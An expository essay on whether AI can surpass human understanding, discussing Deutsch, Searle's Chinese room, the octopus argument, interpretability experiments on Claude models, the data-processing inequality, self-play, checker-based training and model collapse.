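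Yampolskiy's examples also concern skills more than explanations. He quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts your optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. LeCun is sure that you would never learn to see as well as other people, even if this happened in infancy. But you could still understand what was wrong and write a program to correct it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike, so the program could work out which fibres belong next to each other from how often they are active together. Deutsch's claim is about this kind of understanding, which a person can have without the skill.

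LeCun returned to the subject in December 2025, when he said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general over the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they can't. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had given chess as an example of something people are bad at, but Hassabis thought it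 more remarkable that people had invented the game.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly answering different questions, since LeCun was considering what people can do with the brains they have, and Hassabis was considering what a brain could do with unlimited resources. Hassabis's argument also has the same gap as Deutsch's. A Turing machine can run any program, but to learn something it has to find the right program. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could run a program that speaks Portuguese, but it would never learn Portuguese by itself.

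LeCun and three others replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is also true of machines. If a lamp is controlled by 300 switches, writing down an arbitrary rule for when it is on could take 2³⁰⁰ bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store most such rules. What matters is whether machines can solve important problems that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues think they can, and propose that AI researchers aim for systems that learn to beat people at important tasks and to do things people can't.

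### Fifty years of work in six months

Even if Deutsch is right that machines could exceed people only in degree, the difference might be enormous. Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a good researcher does, but 100 times faster. It would do 50 years of thinking in six months. If 1,000 copies worked at once and shared their results, they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work in the same six months.

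Experiments would slow the machine down, because cells and crystals don't grow faster when the researcher thinks faster. Suppose the researcher spends 40 of their 50 years thinking and the other ten waiting for 20 experiments that take six months each.

| Who does the work | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One human researcher | 50 years |
| Fast machine, if the work is all thinking | 6 months |
| Fast machine, one experiment after another | 10.4 years |
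| Fast machine with copies, all experiments at once | about 11 months |

The last row applies only if no experiment depends on the result of an earlier one. Copies also think alike, so they are more likely than a thousand different people to all miss the same error.

Suppose that a human colleague tries to keep up with a single fast machine whose work is all thinking, and that a person can read and understand a piece of research in a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it. Every six months, the machine produces enough research to take the colleague five years to read. After five years, the colleague is 45 years behind. The colleague could understand any one of the results but will never have time to understand most of them.

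Deutsch accepts that differences in degree can be large. In the essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. He would reply to the colleague's problem that people can speed up their thinking with the same technology, as they have done since they invented writing. Patel doubts that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. Writing helps us to think, but it doesn't make neurons fire 100 times faster, and anyone who wanted that would probably have to replace them. Deutsch would then be right that machines could not leave people behind, but his claim would depend on some people becoming machines.

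A similar problem arises for anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with humans. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. To rule this out, they compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years with the technology of 2010. Deutsch's claim is much easier to defend if people may use any future technology than if they have only their own brains and a notebook.

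### Explanations too large to hold in mind

Human working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at one moment, has room for only about four items. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues showed academics and graduate students graphs in which several variables affected one another. Participants' performance dropped sharply when they had to relate four variables and was no better than chance with five.

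A commenter on the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that finite capacity restricts which theories people can entertain, and calls this "effectively a qualitative limit". The commenter adds that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so inborn ways of thinking might limit them permanently.

Notes remove the limit on working memory for many purposes. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper the task is 100 small multiplications and some addition. A mathematician can likewise check a thousand-page proof one line at a time. Understanding the proof is harder because it requires seeing how the parts fit together, which people manage by grouping them. A chess master sees a familiar formation instead of six separate pieces, and a mathematician treats a proved theorem as a single item.

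Nobody knows whether every explanation can be divided up like this. Suppose a disease depends on 50 genes, each on or off, and the effect of each gene depends on all the others. There are about 10¹⁵ combinations. If they follow no pattern, there is nothing to explain, and a machine could only store a longer list than we can. But if they follow a pattern in which 12 factors interact at once, a machine with a large working memory might grasp the whole pattern, while a person could follow only a few factors at a time. The person could still use notes and a simulation to work out what would happen in a new case, which meets the minimum standard for understanding, but might never understand the disease without those aids.

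Limits on working memory probably do put some explanations beyond unaided humans, but it is much less clear that any are beyond humans with tools and enough time. Time may be the more serious limit, since people die. If it took 60 years to learn what earlier researchers had discovered about a subject, hardly anyone would live long enough to add to it. Teams can divide up the subject, and better teaching can shorten the time needed to learn it, as it has for calculus, which teenagers now learn. But a team can have an explanation that none of its members fully understands.

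### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways to exceed human intelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing group or individual. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as people think better than other animals. The fast researcher is an example of the first, and its thousand cooperating copies of the second. Deutsch can accept both, but he has to deny the third if "better" means that it could understand things we never could.

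Quality might also mean better judgement about which ideas to try. Suppose a new drug has a trillion possible designs and only one works. Someone who tests one design a second, in no particular order, may need more than 30,000 years. Someone with the same speed and memory, but enough judgement to narrow the choice to a thousand, needs at most 17 minutes. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to a crude search fails in almost every realistic problem, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. Deutsch could describe good judgement as knowledge, which people can acquire. But if the judgement consists of billions of weights in a neural network, a person may never be able to learn it, even if they can use it.

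Bostrom observes that a superintelligence of any of these three forms could in time create the other two. People could do the same if they can build even one of them. In this indirect sense, people and all three forms have the same reach, but Genewein and colleagues exclude this sense when they restrict people to the technology of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measure intelligence by average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. This unequal weighting avoids the no-free-lunch theorem. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. The scale has no special boundary at human level. This is compatible with Deutsch's view, since a machine might score higher than people only because it learned faster.

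The paper describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- using more computing power and data;
- finding fundamentally new methods;
- organising many AI systems into groups;
- having AI systems improve their successors.

These routes can reinforce one another, and Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least where many systems work together. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence even if none were cleverer than a person. Deutsch could agree with all of this, because it requires only speed and numbers. A new method, or a successor that used one, might also produce a mind of higher quality, but the paper does not prove that it would.

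Among the possible obstacles Genewein and colleagues discuss is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, so they may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. They would then be superhuman only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. Deutsch also holds that machines could not exceed people in kind, but his reason is that no explanations are beyond human reach. The barrier would keep machines from reaching such explanations even if they exist. The barrier might be temporary, since a machine that learned from its own experiments would not depend on human concepts in the same way.

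## Whether machines understand, and whether they need to

A machine can form new concepts only if it can have concepts at all, and Searle denied that running a program gives a computer any. He was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese room

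*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Readers will say he didn't eat it, although they were never told so. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it contained general information about restaurants.

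Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him batches of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for matching the shapes and sending some back. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the shapes he sends back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

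He later gave the argument a formal core, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms":

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

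The Chinese room is meant to support the third step of Searle's argument. In 1996 Chalmers answered with a parody, in which following a recipe is not enough for making a cake because recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not enough for crumbliness. A recipe on paper has no crumbs, but following it is a physical process that produces some. Searle could reply that the crumbs come from the flour and the oven. In his view, a program contributes only the steps from one arrangement of symbols to the next. So the dispute depends on whether understanding is like crumbliness, which requires certain ingredients, or like addition, which an abacus and a chip can both really do.

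### Searle's answers to the replies

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding his calculations produced. If he memorised different rules, for turning one string of digits into another, and the digits encoded chess moves, he could beat the world champion without knowing he was playing a game. Asking him about chess would tell us very little about how good the play was. Searle could say that winning at chess isn't understanding, but he would still need a reason to treat the man's ignorance as proof that nothing in him understands.

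The scale of the task also makes the example hard to imagine. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic steps to produce each piece of a word. At one step a second, the man would need more than 4,000 years to produce the first piece. Speed may not matter to whether a process understands, but our intuitions about such a man are weak evidence.

Searle adds that if the systems reply were right, his stomach would also count as a thinker, since it too can be described as processing information. A stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers, but Searle anticipates this objection. He says that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people outside the room, who could interpret his digestion the same way if they liked.

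The *robot reply* is to give the computer a camera and limbs. Searle notes that the reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs. He doesn't know this, so the symbols mean no more to him than before.

Defenders of the *brain-simulator reply* propose a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who follows a rule book to turn valves in a network of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, since they lack the brain's causal powers. This is his hardest answer to defend, because the output would include fluent Chinese claims of understanding, and explanations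 of the story for anyone who doubted them.

Searle's argument rules out understanding that comes from a program alone, but it doesn't rule out understanding in silicon. He accepts that people could build a machine that understands if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he allows that a different chemistry might have those powers. He also concedes that if a robot behaved like us over a wide enough range, he would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with a mind, until he learned that it ran a program.

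### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about systems that learn only from text. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk until she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

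Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Because a system that receives only forms gets one side of this relation, they conclude that it cannot learn the other side, however many forms it receives.

The bear example was also supposed to show where such a system would fail. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. Current models give sensible answers because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could consistently reply that a model may give good advice without knowing what a bear is, but then the example no longer distinguishes a system that grasps meaning from one that doesn't.

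One of the critics' replies to the claim about meaning is that a word's meaning consists largely in how people use it. This works well for a word like "although", which doesn't name anything you can point at, but less well for "bear".

Another reply is that a speaker's words can get their reference from the speaker's community. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. In 2023 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since it learns them from that community's texts. But a parrot can also pick up the word "elm" from people, so a supporter of this reply has to explain what else a speaker needs. If a speaker must also intend to use the word as others do, the reply depends on whether a model can have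 that intention.

The simplest reply is to train the system on more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connect words with something else, such as pictures. Many large models now train on images, and many also learn from the results of running code, so the octopus is a poor analogy for them.

### Inner grasp and ability

People who argue about the Chinese room often have different accounts of understanding. On the *inner-grasp account*, understanding is an inner state that a system might lack however well it performs. On the *ability account*, understanding something means being able to explain it, use it to make predictions, apply it to new cases and correct one's own mistakes about it.

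If understanding is an inner grasp, performance can't prove that a system has it. Critics asked Searle how he knew that other people understood anything, except from their behaviour. He replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we know who has it. The distinction is fair, but we still need some way to tell. In judging dogs and apes, he relies on both how they behave and the fact that they are made of similar stuff to us. A computer fails the second part of this test however it behaves.

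The table of every possible conversation that Aaronson describes is a problem for the ability account. Block used such a machine in 1981 to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, since the machine only looks up its answers. A defender of the ability account can require that the abilities come from something more compact and general than a list. Researchers can then use behavioural experiments to test whether a system has the abilities, and *interpretability* research, which examines a network's internal workings, to test what produces them. Neither method can show that a system has the kind of inner grasp Searle has in mind.

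### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams don't work for models if models misunderstand things in ways that people don't. They call the resulting appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

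"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples, generate its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. For classification, the paper reports double the actual error rate, so that guessing would score 1.

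| Task after a correct definition | Published rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to generate a correct example 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in less than 2%. Such training does not seem to fix the problem in general, because o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models had to grade answers to questions they had written themselves. Its grades were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with about 23% for GPT-4o.

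On the ability account, these results show that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding. The models may still have had some understanding, since they classified nearly three quarters of the examples correctly. It is also unclear how different people are from the models. Pupils often recite rules that they can't apply, and although Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would do better, they support this with examples of the models' mistakes rather than scores from people who took the same tests. Some of the right answers were matters of judgement, such as whether a post on Reddit showed a particular bias. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and companies have since released several generations of successors, so the error rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

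### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

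Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights, which is tiny compared with most language models. Its predictions of the planets' positions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further on examples of the force on a planet, to see how it would predict the other forces. If it had learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

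Its forces were badly wrong. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

This test was hard in one respect. A planet's path alone doesn't determine the force on it, because the force depends on the planet's mass and the path hardly does. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

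In a smaller test, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the path of a planet with ten forces filled in, and had to supply the missing ones for 450 points in time. Most of the results were poor, but the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and still fail to see that it applied. Recognising when a law applies is part of understanding it, but the test doesn't separate that failure from others, such as mistakes in a long calculation.

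In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the small network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as separate symbols, like words. The network therefore had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it had only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the training data to stabilize the predictions, and varied how many past positions the network received as input.

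Newton's laws need only two. For short time steps, we have approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without a force, a body that moves from 3 to 5 in one time step will move to 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 in the next. Gravity shifts that position by an amount that depends on the acceleration. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something like the acceleration to predict the next one, whereas a network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

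Liu and colleagues could read the force almost exactly from the internal numbers of a network given two positions, with a fit of about 0.999. In a network given a hundred positions, the fit for the force fell to about 0.9, and the internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse instead. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because noise affected it less.

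These results suggest that transformers can represent forces but often don't need to. The results don't show that a network would find Newton's law unaided, because the researchers chose two positions knowing that two are enough. Even if researchers can read a quantity from a network's internal numbers, the network may be unable to use that quantity for a new task, which is the ability Vafa and colleagues tested.

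### Changing a concept inside a model

Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering an internal state and seeing which answers change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced that result.

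Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended this work at Anthropic, with many of their examples coming from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. At a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the network's internal numbers would affect its final layer, and so the chance of each word, now or later in the text. The average over a thousand varied prompts is

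*J* = E[∂*h*_final/∂*h*]

where *h* stands for the internal numbers at that layer and *h*_final for those at the last. Averaging removes effects peculiar to a single prompt. What remains links each word in the vocabulary to a direction in the network's internal numbers, and researchers can check which of these directions are active.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe some of the results in an invited commentary. As Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report, a model that had to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence first had 9 and then 7 active internally, without writing either. When it read a passage in Spanish, the concept "Spanish" was active. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "French", and the model's answers changed:

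| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |

One internal concept was therefore involved in three quite different answers, as we would expect if the model had a general idea of which language it was reading. Continuing the passage didn't depend on that concept. When the researchers suppressed the most active concepts of this kind, the model kept most of its basic abilities but got worse at tasks that required flexible reasoning.

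On the ability account, this is good evidence that some of the model's answers come from reusable concepts rather than a list, but not that the concepts are accurate or that the model always uses them when it should. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word. Dehaene and Naccache see the finding as a landmark but list ways the model differs from the brain, including its lack of a body, lasting memories of events and activity that continues by itself.

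Models may also explain their own workings badly. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a system reached its answer. But the mismatch doesn't show that the model failed to understand addition, since people sometimes invent explanations of their own behaviour too.

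### An alien intelligence or a functional understanding

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One warning comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's unintended movements, and usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer.

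Other researchers think current systems do understand in the functional sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a model can't predict the next word well without understanding what came before it. In 2025, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz drew a more qualified conclusion from interpretability research. They distinguish between having a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that connects the facts. They think language models have internal structures that work like all three, though often in ways very unlike ours.

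Mitchell could accept much of this, since a mechanism can be alien and still work. She and Hinton disagree mainly about how far success on known tests predicts success elsewhere. Hinton's argument assumes too much here, because the orbit network predicted the motion of planets very well without any usable idea of force. But Mitchell's warning doesn't imply that the models' abilities are fake. To show that they are fake, a critic has to find a control test that the model fails, as Hans failed one.

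### Whether a better designer has to understand

Suppose the people outside Searle's room ask, in Chinese, for a bridge design. If the rules are as good as he assumes, he will send out a design as good as a Chinese engineer's. With better rules, he might send out one that no engineer could equal. The bridge would carry traffic even though he wouldn't know he had designed anything. His argument that such a system doesn't understand therefore sets no limit on what it can produce. The argument also gives no reason to think that anyone could write the rules, because he assumes them for the sake of argument.

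Some real designs have come from processes that understood nothing on either account. For a NASA mission launched in 2006, engineers used a program that varied the shape of an antenna at random, simulated each version and kept the best. The result looked like a bent paper clip and met the mission's requirements. But people had chosen the goal and built the simulator, so the example shows only that a narrow search can produce a good design without understanding it.

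Searle's Chinese room doesn't show that real novelty requires understanding, because the room's answers are as good as those of someone who understands Chinese. A critic who thinks that real novelty, unlike a better antenna, requires the inner grasp Searle describes would have to show that this grasp affects what a system produces. That would take a separate argument that no program could give such answers, which Penrose tried to provide.

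The claim is more plausible if the critic means understanding as an ability. Someone who knows Newton's laws can plan a flight to the Moon, but knowing only Kepler's ellipses isn't enough, because a spacecraft leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that generalising far beyond familiar cases requires a grasp of the underlying mechanism. To turn this into an objection to machines, the critic must name a kind of result that search and testing can't reach without such a grasp. They must also show that machines fail to reach it for that reason, rather than for lack of data, time or tools, and that no training could overcome the failure.

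Vafa and colleagues provide a little of this evidence. Among networks trained on the board game Othello, those whose extrapolations were more consistent with the state of the board also did better at new tasks about the board. But they compared only five types of network, and the later work on orbits suggests that changing a network's design can supply structure it lacked.

Critics should also avoid holding machines to a standard of understanding that human inventors would fail. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits the efficiency of any heat engine. Engineers had greatly improved the engine in the meantime, largely by trial and measurement. With Carnot's theory, they could then work out which further improvements were impossible, which they could never have established by trial and error.

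## Whether machines can learn beyond what they were taught

Steam engineers learned from trials because real engines did things they had not predicted, whereas a language model trained to predict text learns only from what people have already written. Critics often conclude that such a system can only recombine its training data. Landgrebe and Smith call this interpolation, or filling the gaps between known examples, and suspect that many high test scores reflect little else. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine reasoning, argues similarly in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models that answer without first reasoning at length retrieve and blend patterns from their training, and fail even easy tasks of an unfamiliar kind.

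But recombination can produce something new. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold. Almost nobody had connected the two. Working only from published text, Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. The objection therefore holds only if there is a limit on what recombination can produce, and one theorem of information theory appears to set such a limit.

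### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information between two things, measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*)

H(*X*) is our uncertainty about *X*, and H(*X*|*Y*) is what remains once we know *Y*. Suppose that a source *X* produces data *Y*, and that someone computes *Z* from *Y* without looking at *X* again. The data-processing inequality states that

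I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*)

For example, someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time tells you how it landed. The report gives you about 0.53 of the 1 bit you lack. You can translate the report, summarise it or feed it to a network, but the result will never contain more than 0.53 bits about the coin. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise the total to about 0.74.

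Let *X* be the world, *Y* the training text and *Z* the trained network. The network cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. If the text contains no information about how many fish live in a certain pond, no amount of training on it will reveal the number.

The inequality still allows a network to hold more knowledge than any of its teachers, because it compares the network with the whole text, and no single writer knows everything in that text. It also doesn't account for the work of extracting information, so, like Chaitin's theorems, it limits information and not ability. Suppose I multiply two secret 300-digit primes and publish the product. The product determines the primes, so it already contains all the information about them, yet nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them. A program that did so would add no information in this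 sense, but it could break much of the encryption on the internet.

The inequality also stops applying once the system looks at *X* again. A program that measures the pond, or runs an experiment, gets information that was not in its training text.

### Learning from games against itself

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go without any human games. It started with the rules and a network that chose moves at random. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had selected and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the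 champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a network on the games of human experts. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. The human games contained useful knowledge, but imitation alone does not train a network to play better than the people it copies.

Everything AlphaGo Zero learned was a consequence of the rules of Go, so its learning does not violate the data-processing inequality. Learning by self-play depends on having rules that determine who won, which most of life lacks. It can also leave gaps in what a program learns. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The program found a way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo badly misjudged. Self-play had rarely produced such positions, so KataGo had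 learned little about them. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the technique and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

A system can sometimes surpass its teachers merely by imitating them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to continue the records of human chess games. If *k* players would choose move *y* in position *x* with probabilities *f*₁ to *fₖ*, a perfect imitator of the whole group learns the average:

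*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*|*x*)]

If the program imitates its teachers by choosing moves with these probabilities, it earns their average score, so it cannot beat the best of them. It can instead always choose the most probable move, which engineers call sampling at a low temperature.

Suppose three players each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that neither of the others makes. Averaged over the three players, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. A program trained on their moves that always picks the most probable one will get this position right every time, although each player usually gets it wrong. If all three players made the same blunder, however, the program would make it every time.

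Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks of 50 million weights, which saw only the text of the games and had to work out the rules from it. One network trained on games by players rated at most 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At the lowest temperature, both played at around 1500. A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did no better than the players whose games it trained on, and those players' moves in common positions were less varied. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game where a blunder would have been serious.

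This refutes the idea that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates. It is weaker evidence for original thought, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Their networks removed errors, but the researchers offer no evidence that removing errors leads to solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Learning from a checker

A third method, a form of reinforcement learning, lets a model attempt a problem many times, has a program check the results, and adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to learn from in 200 attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training raised a model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71%. The model had no human-written solutions to imitate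 during this stage.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that training a model on its own output works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and works less well where it can't. The survey ranks checkers from formal proof verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's own opinion of its work. Without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their reasoning, and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. In one study the survey cites, nine models revised their own literary translations, and the revisions read more smoothly but were not consistently more faithful to the original.

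In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after the training, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the originals caught up and then solved more problems. This could happen on a ten-problem test if the original model solved each problem in 2% of its attempts, while the trained model solved eight of them in 90% of its attempts and never solved the other two. With several hundred attempts per problem, the original would probably solve all ten.

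| Model | Problems solved with 1 attempt each (average) | Problems solved with 256 attempts each (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Trained | 7.2 | 8 |

Training has made this model far more reliable but narrower. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Lucky guesses also inflate the original model's score. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed 256 different numbers would be right about a quarter of the time. When another group counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the original ones, even with many attempts.

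The dispute matters less to the recombination objection than it may seem. A program that types random letters has some chance of producing any proof, but nobody would say it can already prove theorems. If training turns a one-in-a-million success into a likely one, the model can do something it could not do in practice before. Yue's result does show that training with a checker can fail to widen the range of problems a model solves, and can even narrow it.

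### When models learn from their own output

Language models trained on other models' output can deteriorate when nothing checks that output, an effect researchers call model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

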